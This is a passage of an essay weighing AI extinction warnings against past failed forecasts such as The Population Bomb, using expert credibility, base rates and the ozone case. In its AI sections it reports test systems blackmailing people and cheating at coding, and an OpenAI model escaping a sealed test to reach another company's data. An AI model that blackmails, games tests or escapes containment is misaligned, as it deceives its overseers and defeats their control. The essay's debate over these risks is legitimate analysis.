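Other specialists had disagreed in print before Ehrlich's book came out. In 1967 Donald Bogue, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published "The End of the Population Explosion" in the quarterly *The Public Interest*. He expected the world's population growth rate to fall every year and come close to zero by about 2000. The rate did start to fall within a few years, but it was still about 1.3% in 2000. Colin Clark, an agricultural economist at Oxford, calculated in *Population Growth and Land Use* (1967)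 that the Earth could feed 47 billion people on an American diet. His figure may be far too high, and his degree was in chemistry, but he and Bogue both worked on the subjects Ehrlich was forecasting.

A reader who counted expert opinions in 1968 would probably have sided with Ehrlich and been misled. The pessimists were not fully independent of each other, since they had all watched the same two failed monsoons. Many experts also shared Ehrlich's worry about population, which was easy to mistake for support for his forecast. In *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, Kovarik (2026) lists the oceanographer Roger Revelle among the older scientists who had warned that population might outgrow food, and notes that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug used his 1970 Nobel lecture to agree with Ehrlich that population growth had to slow. But Borlaug thought the new grains had given the world some time, whereas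 Ehrlich had told readers that no crash programme could prevent hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s.

The head of the UN's food agency and the chancellor of a leading farm college disagreed about whether famine was coming, so a careful reader could still have seen that nobody was in a position to call it certain.

The test worked much better on *The Jupiter Effect*. Charles Richter, the most famous seismologist in the world, dismissed the theory in the year the book appeared, and Bolt's review followed in 1975. According to the Geophysical Institute, the astronomer Jean Meeus also wrote in 1975 that the Jupiter Effect "does not exist". Asimov supported the book, but he was not a seismologist. A reader needed only to look for earthquake specialists to find that they were against it.

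### Credentials and out-of-field forecasts

Goldman explains that a degree is a kind of testimony, because established members of a field confer it when they are satisfied that the student has mastered its methods and basic facts. A layperson therefore can't use the degree as evidence of the holder's competence in other fields.

Ehrlich's 1957 doctoral dissertation was on the structure and classification of butterflies. But the 1970 paperback described his specialty as "population biology", and many readers must have taken that to mean the study of human population. In the book, Ehrlich correctly defined it as the branch of biology that deals with groups of organisms. He understood how populations grow better than most people, and his chapter on doubling times was sound. But the famine he predicted depended on how fast Indian farmers would adopt a new wheat, and he had no special knowledge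 of that.

Readers of *The Jupiter Effect* faced the same difficulty, since its authors' doctorates were in astronomy, not seismology. Decades later, the host of BackStory still introduced one of them, Plagemann, as "an earthquake guy".

An academic title like Ehrlich's could strongly influence readers. In Angry Bear's *Paul Ehrlich and me*, a scientist who had to read *The Population Bomb* in college remembers being "beguiled by its arguments" and probably by the author's stature too. Ehrlich also relied on his stature. According to the same article, he wrote in 2023 that if he was always wrong then so was science, since his work, including *The Population Bomb*, was always peer-reviewed.

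Peer review normally means that specialists in the subject look for mistakes before publication. According to the acknowledgments in Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, twelve members of the Stanford biology group read and commented on the whole manuscript. Other readers included a psychologist, several medical researchers, a historian, an entomologist, his lawyer and his mother, an English teacher. Another was Kenneth Watt, the UC Davis ecologist who would say in 1970 that the world might be eleven degrees colder by 2000. Ehrlich did use specialists' published work, such as the demographer Kingsley Davis's figures on falling death rates, but he listed no agronomist, demographer or agricultural economist among the readers who could have checked how he used it.

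The main reason to be careful with a forecast outside its author's field is that the author keeps the academic title and the confidence but no longer has colleagues who would catch the errors. The author may also not know which statements specialists regard as settled. Bolt complained that *The Jupiter Effect* presented one speculation about faults as dogma and another as proved, and an astronomer could easily have made those mistakes in good faith.

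Forecasting outside one's field is only a warning sign. Tetlock's experts did about as well on questions outside their specialties as on questions inside them, so specialists seem to have had little extra foresight in politics. William Paddock knew plant diseases, but his forecast of famine by 1975 was as wrong as Ehrlich's. A reader who knows that an author is outside his field has reason to ignore the author's title and look at the other evidence, but not to assume that a specialist's forecast would be right.

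Using the test also takes a little expertise, because readers have to know that population biology is different from demography and that astronomers do not study the Earth's crust. Reference librarians could have helped, but few people who see the words "Stanford professor" think to ask one.

### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks a novice should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. He has in mind not only liars but also sincere experts whose interests may bias them. He cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies paid for by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies.

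According to *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026), Ehrlich founded the campaign group Zero Population Growth in 1968 with Richard Bowers and Charles Remington. He became its first president. The last pages of the 1970 printing of *The Population Bomb* invited readers to join for $5, or $2 if they were students. David Brower, the director of the Sierra Club, also a campaign group, had asked for the book and written its foreword. He called it "a first-rate battle tract". Readers could therefore see that it was a campaigner's book.

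It is hard to know how much a forecaster's campaigning should count against his forecast, since a man who sincerely believed that hundreds of millions of people were about to starve would naturally start a campaign. The optimists had interests as well. Boerma ran an agency whose purpose was to raise harvests, so he had reason to believe that harvests would rise, and Clark was a Catholic who opposed birth control. Checking for such interests could not have shown a reader in 1968 who was right, but it gave good reason to look for an account by somebody who was not recruiting for a cause.

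The idea for a book about the Jupiter effect came from a publisher who wanted something sensational. This was the most telling fact about *The Jupiter Effect*, but Gribbin disclosed it only much later. Readers could see, however, that two scientists had taken an alarming theory to the public before persuading seismologists. Bolt hinted at this when he wrote that their concern would presumably lead the two to publish "stricter arguments in appropriate journals".

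### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can check old forecasts without understanding how the experts made them because, as he points out, a question can be difficult at one time and easy at another. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see.

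In 1968, Ehrlich had no record of forecasting harvests. Gribbin and Plagemann had no record of forecasting earthquakes, and nobody else had a good one. Readers could still have checked earlier warnings like theirs. *Road to Survival*, the book that had alarmed Ehrlich as a student, was 20 years old, and since its publication the world had gained about a billion people and its death rate had fallen. This was a reason to want strong proof of Ehrlich's claim that food had only now begun to run out, though it did not refute him.

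Later readers had better evidence, because they could begin to compare the book's forecast with events. Most copies probably sold after Ehrlich first appeared with Carson in February 1970. In July 1968, two months after publication, India had issued a postage stamp celebrating its "wheat revolution". India's 1969–70 grain harvest came to about 99 million tonnes, above the range that Louis Bean, whom Ehrlich had quoted on Indian grain, had thought likely. The 1971 edition also omitted the sentence about Indian self-sufficiency, which a reader could have noticed by comparing it with an older copy.

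## Who compares AI warnings with these books, and how strong is their case?

Someone who reads a warning about AI in 2026 is in much the same position as a reader of *The Population Bomb* in 1968, because the predicted event is still in the future. Critics who compare the two warnings make three arguments, often without separating them, though a reader can accept any one without the others. The first is that earlier warnings failed, so this one probably will too. The second is that old and new warnings have a common cause, because the public wants such stories and intellectuals slide from "this could happen" to "this will happen soon". The third is that nobody can test the AI warnings.

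### Induction from the record

In 2023 Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old scares about new technology, compared the AI warnings with Ehrlich's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had just written in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI was the death of everyone on Earth. The newsletter's article, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, opens with a sentence from Ehrlich's CBS interview that could pass for Yudkowsky's: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". It called both men fatalists and fearmongers, and forecast, without giving a date, that history would prove Yudkowsky "just as wrong as Ehrlich".

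The two men are less alike than the quotations suggest. Ehrlich was a Stanford professor who set a deadline without conditions. Yudkowsky has no research degree, so he barely counts as a credentialed author, and according to Palladium he now deliberately avoids naming dates. The closest the newsletter found to a deadline was his remark that children conceived in 2022, who will start kindergarten in about 2028, had "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten".

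According to The Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer grouped this with Malthus and Y2K as a warning that came to nothing, but added that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) criticized *AI 2027*. He quoted its worst ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and remarked that 2027, its authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away. The passage he quoted puts the killing in the middle of 2030, and 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, but a reader of his remark could easily conclude that they expected extinction in 2027. If everyone is alive in January 2028, that won't mean *AI 2027* was wrong about extinction.

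None of these critics counts the warnings that proved sound, so their examples don't support any base rate.

### The charge that nobody can test the warnings

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They don't mention Ehrlich. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their critics expect their work to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

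Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot foresee what motives training will give an AI. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having surviving offspring and produced creatures that love ice cream. They say a powerful enough AI with similarly strange motives would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

Barnett and colleagues reply that this theory makes predictions only about machines that do not exist yet. When present-day AI systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers trained them to seem friendly. When a system blackmails somebody in a test or cheats at coding, they count it in favour of the theory. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison everyone. He might be, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

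Barnett and colleagues also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection shapes an animal only through its genes, which don't record what it learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual way of training AI, adjusts all the numerical settings of the network directly, which gives much finer control over the result. They think it works more like human learning, in which upbringing predicts values fairly well. They also reject the claim that engineers will get only one try. They expect AI systems to spend a long time at intermediate levels of power, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. During that period, they expect engineers to find and fix faults, as happened with cars and planes.

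Barnett and colleagues call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares closer to theology than to science. If they are right, this conflicts with the induction argument, because a warning that no event could refute cannot be a failed forecast. The forecast in Ehrlich's prologue belongs on the list of failures because it could be tested and it failed. They also write that in science "being wrong is normal", so by their standard Ehrlich's testable forecast of 1968 was better than Yudkowsky's warning.

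The charge fits the later Ehrlich, who said that only his timing was wrong. Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of his, who asked how many years the world must go without ending before a prophet admits that his reason for expecting the end was wrong. The newsletter puts the same question to Yudkowsky, and it's a fair one. Someone on Yudkowsky's side of the debate offered an answer two years later on LessWrong, a forum where many people who fear AI write. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that the community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 felt much like mid-2025. Valentine borrowed a friend's comparison with a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but only loops, and guessed that people would say in 2028 that the dates were a little further off. So far the dates have moved closer. Wennerberg reports that the group behind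 *AI 2027* said in November 2026 that it expected an AI able to match an AI company's own researchers in 2027.

A quiet 2028 would count against predictions of fast progress, but it wouldn't weaken the claim that a superintelligent AI would be lethal whenever it came. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader replied that arguments about machines nobody has built have to rest mostly on logic. That is true, but some of the warnings also imply claims about existing systems, and anyone can check those.

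The probabilities are hard to test too. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complains that nobody asked the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger how he arrived at a better than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Ball thinks the number has no basis. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects other estimates, from the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, to Yann LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, gave 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anybody offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Numbers that far apart can't come from a shared method, so they are better read as statements of how worried each person is.

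### The argument from a common cause

Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, describes how popular fears of doom grow and fade. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if taken to its extreme. He thinks their logic is usually sound. For example, radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Then some of them use looser arguments to give the public a vivid account of how this could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and film-makers leave out the conditions. After twenty or thirty years, people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. Nuclear winter replaced worldwide fallout as a popular fear in the 1980s, and global warming later replaced pollution.

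He thinks AI warnings make the same leap from "possible" to "soon". One of his examples is a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world. She assumed a path she admitted was "relatively unrealistic" because it was easier to analyse. He has some scholarly support. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and human extinction and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", according to a summary by Human-IST, an institute at the University of Fribourg. The review, finished in 2025, misses much of the argument about AI, which goes on outside journals, but it does show that the leap is common.

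The leap has two parts, though, and the critics have done badly on the first, which is that very capable AI is coming soon. In 2023, Pessimists Archive scoffed at the idea that such a system was "anywhere close to being built". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), replying to Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, lists three times, in 2019, 2022 and 2023, when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better. In 2022 the dispute was over whether larger models would learn to add two trophies to one trophy. By October 2026, Alexander writes, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

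This gives much less support to the second part of the leap, from capable AI to people dying, because someone can be right about a trend and wrong about its effects. Ehrlich was nearly right about how fast the population would grow, but the famine he predicted didn't come.

### Does the industry want people to be afraid?

Other critics think the common cause lies in Silicon Valley. In his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He points out that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a political scramble, even though Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher and warnings like his were years old. Ball thinks this happened because the public has learned to see AI's makers as geniuses whose creations only they understand. He also thinks the extinction story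 hides who is responsible. When an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test and reached another company's data, reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and left the model a route to the internet.

The journalist Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, thinks apocalyptic talk adds to the AI industry's hype and helps it raise capital. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to ask for more research. He argues that the cigarette makers sowed doubt about a proven harm, while AI companies draw attention away from present harms by talking about future ones.

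Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, answers these critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, before the company existed and before he worked in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried about the danger.

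This is good evidence that money doesn't explain the fear, and Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. It is weaker evidence that many people came to the fear independently. In 2013 Amodei was debating Yudkowsky, among others. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to start their companies, and James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder. Many worried people may therefore be repeating one man's argument, and if so, their number adds little support for it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with LeCun, took up the cause publicly only in 2023, so their support is probably more independent.

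### When does a warning's popularity count against it?

Newspapers like shark stories and may print a lot of them in a quiet August. Someone who knows this will stop judging the number of sharks by the number of stories, but she still won't know whether there is a shark off her beach.

The reasoning about Goldman's experts also applies to Landau-Taylor's theory. How far a warning should change a reader's mind depends on the ratio between how likely the warning is if the danger is real and how likely it is if not. Suppose she starts with a 5% chance of AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks a popular warning is four times as likely if the danger is real. Hearing one raises her odds to 4 to 19, about 17%. If Landau-Taylor then persuades her that the public would be just as alarmed if there were no danger, the ratio falls to 1 and she goes back to 5%. To count the warning as evidence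 against the danger, she would have to think that popular warnings are more common about unreal dangers than about real ones, and he doesn't argue that.

Whether the ratio is really 1 is partly a question of fact. If appetite alone drove the alarm, it should rise and fall independently of what AI systems can do, and some evidence fits that pattern. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) describes how public talk of extinction faded after 2023, when more than 30,000 people had signed a letter calling for a pause. AI kept improving throughout. The talk came back in September 2026 because of a resignation, although Coxon did point to the OpenAI break-out when CNN asked him how extinction might happen.

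The longer history fits the comparison less well. Landau-Taylor notes that stories of robot uprisings go back to the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and that earlier generations of AI specialists thought they were close to general intelligence. The public enjoyed the stories for a century without much dread, and dread spread only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Since the stories were already popular, the alarm was probably a response to AI's real abilities, though that doesn't prove those abilities are deadly.

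It's also unclear whether the public wants a story about AI catastrophe. A writer in The Spectator Australia argues that climate change offers sin, penance and small good deeds such as recycling, while the AI apocalypse gives ordinary people nothing to do. The audience at a book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked why critics of data centres ignore the extinction warnings.

Another difficulty is Landau-Taylor's list of dooms that never caught on, which includes engineered pandemics, self-replicating nanotechnology and accidents at particle accelerators. He explains that these fitted the story of civilization destroyed by its own hubris less neatly, and that skilled activists chose other causes. But a laboratory accident that destroys the planet fits that story very neatly. If his theory can explain only in hindsight why some dooms spread and others didn't, it has the same fault that Barnett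 and colleagues find in Yudkowsky.

A better test would check whether alarms about dangers that turned out to be real spread differently from alarms about dangers that did not. None of these critics has tried this. Landau-Taylor's history contains material for such a test, since he accepts that smog and dirty rivers were real and that rich countries spent heavily in the 1970s to clean them up.

He also concedes that the failure of activists' vivid predictions may have little bearing on the more careful case behind them. He accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown, so the world must be closer to a man-made catastrophe than it was in 1918, though he can't say whether it is five years away or five hundred. He therefore thinks individual predictions are worth examining. Under his theory, readers should ignore how many people are frightened and how famous they are, and return to the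 arguments about training and control that Barnett and colleagues have with Yudkowsky.

### Are AI forecasts really company plans?

The computer scientist Ben Recht sees *The Population Bomb*, *The Limits to Growth* and *AI 2027* as part of one tradition. Ehrlich made rough calculations, the *Limits* team added a computer model, and the AI forecasters have kept the charts and exponential curves. Recht thinks the numbers give such forecasts an "illusory objectivity" and exclude people who have a right to a say but can't argue in equations. This objection is about who gets to decide, and it would hold even if a forecast were correct.

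Recht's more original claim is that the AI forecasters' successes should impress nobody. The forecasters talk to engineers and listen to speeches by executives and investors, so their predictions describe what the companies already intend to do and have trillions of dollars to carry out. He calls the results "design documents, not forecasts". *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (Recht, 2026) adds that someone can predict well without understanding what they are predicting.

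This partly weakens the forecasters' claim to insight. Ambitious plans often fail, and AI researchers had missed their own targets before, so predicting that this plan would succeed, and roughly when, took some judgement.

Recht's point also separates AI warnings from Ehrlich's. In 1968, plant breeders, farmers and governments were all working to prevent famine, and Ehrlich went wrong largely because he underrated them. With AI, talented people and investors are working to build the capability that the warnings describe. The human ingenuity that Julian Simon bet on therefore makes the forecasts more likely to come true, at least as far as the machines' capability is concerned. The forecasts themselves may even help. Recht (2026), in *Beyond the Forecast*, calls writing a forecast down the first step to making it happen, and if Landau-Taylor is right about Yudkowsky's influence on the founders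 of the AI companies, Yudkowsky's warnings hastened what he feared.

But the companies' plans cover only the capability, and no company plans to release biological weapons in the middle of 2030. Recht writes that the builders want a machine god to rule the Earth by "killing us all or making us pets", but he offers no evidence that they want either. Most of them would presumably work hard to prevent a catastrophe, as the plant breeders did, and whether they would succeed depends on how controllable such machines turn out to be. Recht ends by writing that the technologists' desires "are what should scare us", so a reader who accepts his whole argument will trust the forecasters less but still have reason to worry about the companies.

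## What does the record of past warnings show when it is counted fairly?

Critics who compare AI warnings with *The Population Bomb* choose their examples from warnings that failed. In 2024 Scott Alexander objected to this on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. An online thread had argued that AI would be safe because old fears about coffee proved unfounded. Alexander replied that people have also worried about things that did happen, and that the thread gave no reason to think AI was more like coffee than like those. People have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone who argues that most scares come to nothing must show that empty scares outnumber ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has done this, and suspects that nobody could.

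Alexander also argues that a single failed warning is almost no evidence of how often warnings fail, because somebody who goes looking for failures will find some whether they make up 1% of all warnings or 99%. He admits that his own side also argues from single examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen, but this proves only that an eminent expert was wrong once.

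Alexander cites the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as prophecies of mass death that came true, but he names nobody who prophesied them. This is careless, because a disaster counts as a sound warning only if someone warned of it.

His two comparisons also answer different questions. The share of warnings that are sound is the number of sound warnings divided by the number of all warnings, so dangers that nobody feared don't affect it. Those dangers show that the absence of a warning is little reassurance, which matters to a government deciding how hard to look for trouble but matters less to a reader assessing a warning already made.

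### Which warnings to count

An AI warning belongs to several reference classes at once. One is all doomsday forecasts, where the base rate is zero because the world has not ended. Another is warnings that specialists give about their own technology, where the rate is clearly above zero. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless dosing would breed resistant bacteria, and within a few years resistant strains were common in hospitals. The biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 feared that gene-splicing, which some of them had just invented, might create dangerous germs. No such disaster has followed, but it is hard to know how much credit their precautions deserve. Nobody seems to have counted specialists' warnings about their own technology systematically. Researchers have counted early warnings about the chemicals, drugs and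 diseases that regulators deal with, and many of those were sound.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used historical reference classes, or groups of comparable past cases, to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. The highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest. His estimates of how far AI would take control of the resources humans now control were higher, from 5% to 60%.

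In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning a group of similar cases from which to estimate its probability. A car insurer, by comparison, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and then narrow the group by age or type of car. If they are right, nobody can calculate a 10% chance of extinction by AI from past cases, and critics of AI warnings can't calculate a tiny chance from Paul Ehrlich's failed famine forecast either.

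The insurer can narrow the group because she has millions of drivers, but a narrow class of doomsday forecasts contains few cases. "Warnings by AI researchers that a future system may kill everyone" closely matches the new warnings, but hardly any of its cases have been resolved. "All predictions of the end of the world" has hundreds of resolved cases, but most come from people who calculated the date from scripture.

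*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts catastrophes rather than forecasts. It found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year, or nearly one chance in five per decade. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year. This refutes the loosest version of the critics' case, that such catastrophes never happen. It can't show whether anyone predicted them, and none of the 11 was caused by a machine that escaped human control.

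### The 48 expired apocalypses

The most relevant count for the critics is in *Apocalypse now?* (2021), by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 79 public forecasts of climate-related apocalypse, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the time they wrote, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 forecasts were wrong. The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the apocalypse an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it almost as far away, at an average of 21 years.

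This is a good reason to distrust the next person who says that climate change will end civilization in 20 years. It has several faults as a base rate for warnings in general, and the most serious is that Rode and Fischbeck collected only forecasts of apocalypse. As they point out, people see such forecasts "only in their failure". If one had been fully right, nobody would have been left to compile the list. The list leaves out warnings of smaller disasters, which people could have seen come true.

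The 48 failures are also far from independent, because many came from the same people, including Ehrlich and the future King Charles III. Someone who sets a new deadline whenever the last one passes adds a failure to the list each time, but he has still made only one mistake. Goldman's arithmetic about experts who repeat each other applies to these failures as it does to endorsements.

The list also mixes scientists with princes and campaigners. Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. They also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online, so the public mostly saw the confident ones. A test of whether scientific training makes a warning more reliable would have to exclude the non-scientists.

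Some deadlines of this kind are for acting, not for the catastrophe itself. In March 2009 Prince Charles said in Rio de Janeiro that the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. That deadline ran out in 2017, but by his account the damage would come later. A warning like this is nearly useless as a test, because the lack of a catastrophe by the deadline doesn't show whether he was right.

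Finally, forecasts with short deadlines expire first. Only 11 of the 79 forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 that had expired by 2021 were made in 2000 or later. The 31 forecasts still open tend to look further ahead and cannot yet be judged. Rash, short-term forecasts therefore make up a larger share of the expired group than of the whole collection.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

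Defenders of early action favour a count that Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner published as *The precautionary principle and false alarms* in a 2013 European Environment Agency volume. An earlier version appeared in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Critics of regulation often say that caution leads governments to act against harmless things, and Hansen and Tickner asked how often that had happened. They searched the literature, interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm.

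They then checked each case against a strict definition. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there. For the evidence they went first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and last to the journals. This is how the 88 came out:

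| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Measures against one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four accepted false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, the 1976 swine flu programme, and a maize disease that American officials expected to be as destructive in 1971 as in 1970. A false alarm can be reasonable, as the saccharin warning was. The sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, so the United States required a warning label in 1977. Years later scientists concluded that the mechanism in rats doesn't operate in people, which no official could have known in 1977.

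Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between". They examined 88 cases in which critics of regulation had called a warning a false alarm, and found the accusation correct in four, or one in 22. That figure measures how often those critics were right, not the share of all warnings that are false, because the list leaves out every warning that nobody called a false alarm. Smoking, for example, is not on it, though secondhand smoke appears three times.

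Counting only warnings that regulators acted on also excludes some false alarms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had meanwhile refused the vaccine. This was a clear false alarm in the ordinary sense, but Hansen and Tickner set it aside because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. The 11 unregulated cases also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women, so it would be wrong to count them all as false alarms.

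The share of false alarms depends heavily on how one counts the doubtful cases. Among only the 28 real risks and the four accepted false alarms, one alarm in eight was false. Counting the 11 unregulated cases as false raises the share to 15 out of 43, or 35%. Counting the 32 undecided cases as false too raises it to 47 out of 75, or 63%. Neither extreme is reasonable, but the 88 cases aren't enough to determine where the true rate lies between them.

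### Mazur's 31 warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair test, because someone else had chosen his cases before the outcomes were known. He took 31 health warnings from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971, and asked a generation later which had been right. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his 2004 book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

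That is a base rate of 58%, and a reader can judge a warning more accurately by looking at where it came from. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. True warnings were also more likely to appear when newspapers were not already full of other health threats.

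Mazur found that warnings that sources or journalists had pushed hard were as likely to be valid as those that had received routine coverage. Heavy publicity is therefore not evidence for or against a warning. Landau-Taylor, who argues that the public has an appetite for certain dooms, advises ignoring the excitement, and Mazur's result supports that advice. It gives no support to critics who treat the excitement as a sign that the warning is false.

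Mazur's sample is small and covers threats to health in the United States, none of which could have ended civilization. The scoring is also open to argument. In 1959 American officials warned shoppers about cranberries contaminated with a weedkiller that might cause cancer. Resources calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner put it among the undecided cases. The blogger algon33 argues that even the warnings people laugh at were partly right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did help bring about revolutions. By that standard, almost any warning of social change would count as partly right, since most large changes hurt somebody. A fair count should depend on whether the harm came on roughly the scale stated. Ehrlich's famine fails that test because it was at most a fortieth of the size he forecast.

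### The ozone warning

The warning that most troubles a simple count is one that people heeded. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower air breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere over many years, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that ultraviolet light:

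Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland expected the loss to build up slowly over decades, and CFC manufacturers disputed that it would happen at all.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Nobody had forecast this loss, which happened because reactions on icy clouds in the polar winter release chlorine in a much more active form. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later phased out CFCs. In a 2009 NASA simulation without these controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The ozone layer is now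 slowly recovering.

The ozone warning can fairly be called "self-defeating" because it meets both tests: governments cited the science when they acted, and measurements over Antarctica showed that the harm had begun before they did. Ehrlich's famine forecast meets neither. Yet someone who compared the ozone forecast with the world in 2026 would find no ruined ozone layer and might count the warning as a failure, as some people have. Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms took its ozone entry from a 1994 book by the American writers Joseph Bast, Peter Hill and Richard Rue. However, the publisher's page for Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* refers to "broad agreement that CFCs destroy stratospheric ozone".

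Any tally of past warnings depends on what counts as a success. The ozone warning failed if the test is whether the catastrophe happened, but succeeded if the test is whether the danger was real. A reader deciding whether to take a new warning seriously needs the second test, because the best warnings save people by alarming them.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a post defending AI warnings, includes Will Petillo's list of doomsday claims that many experts supported. He scores the Malthusian food crisis as false, the ozone hole and nuclear war as true but averted, and climate change as probably true and mostly averted, and concludes that such warnings are right more often than not. Petillo says he worked from memory. Four cases are too few to support a rate, and the evidence for them is uneven, since the ozone hole could be measured with instruments but nobody can measure how close the world came to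 nuclear war.

### Laplace's rule

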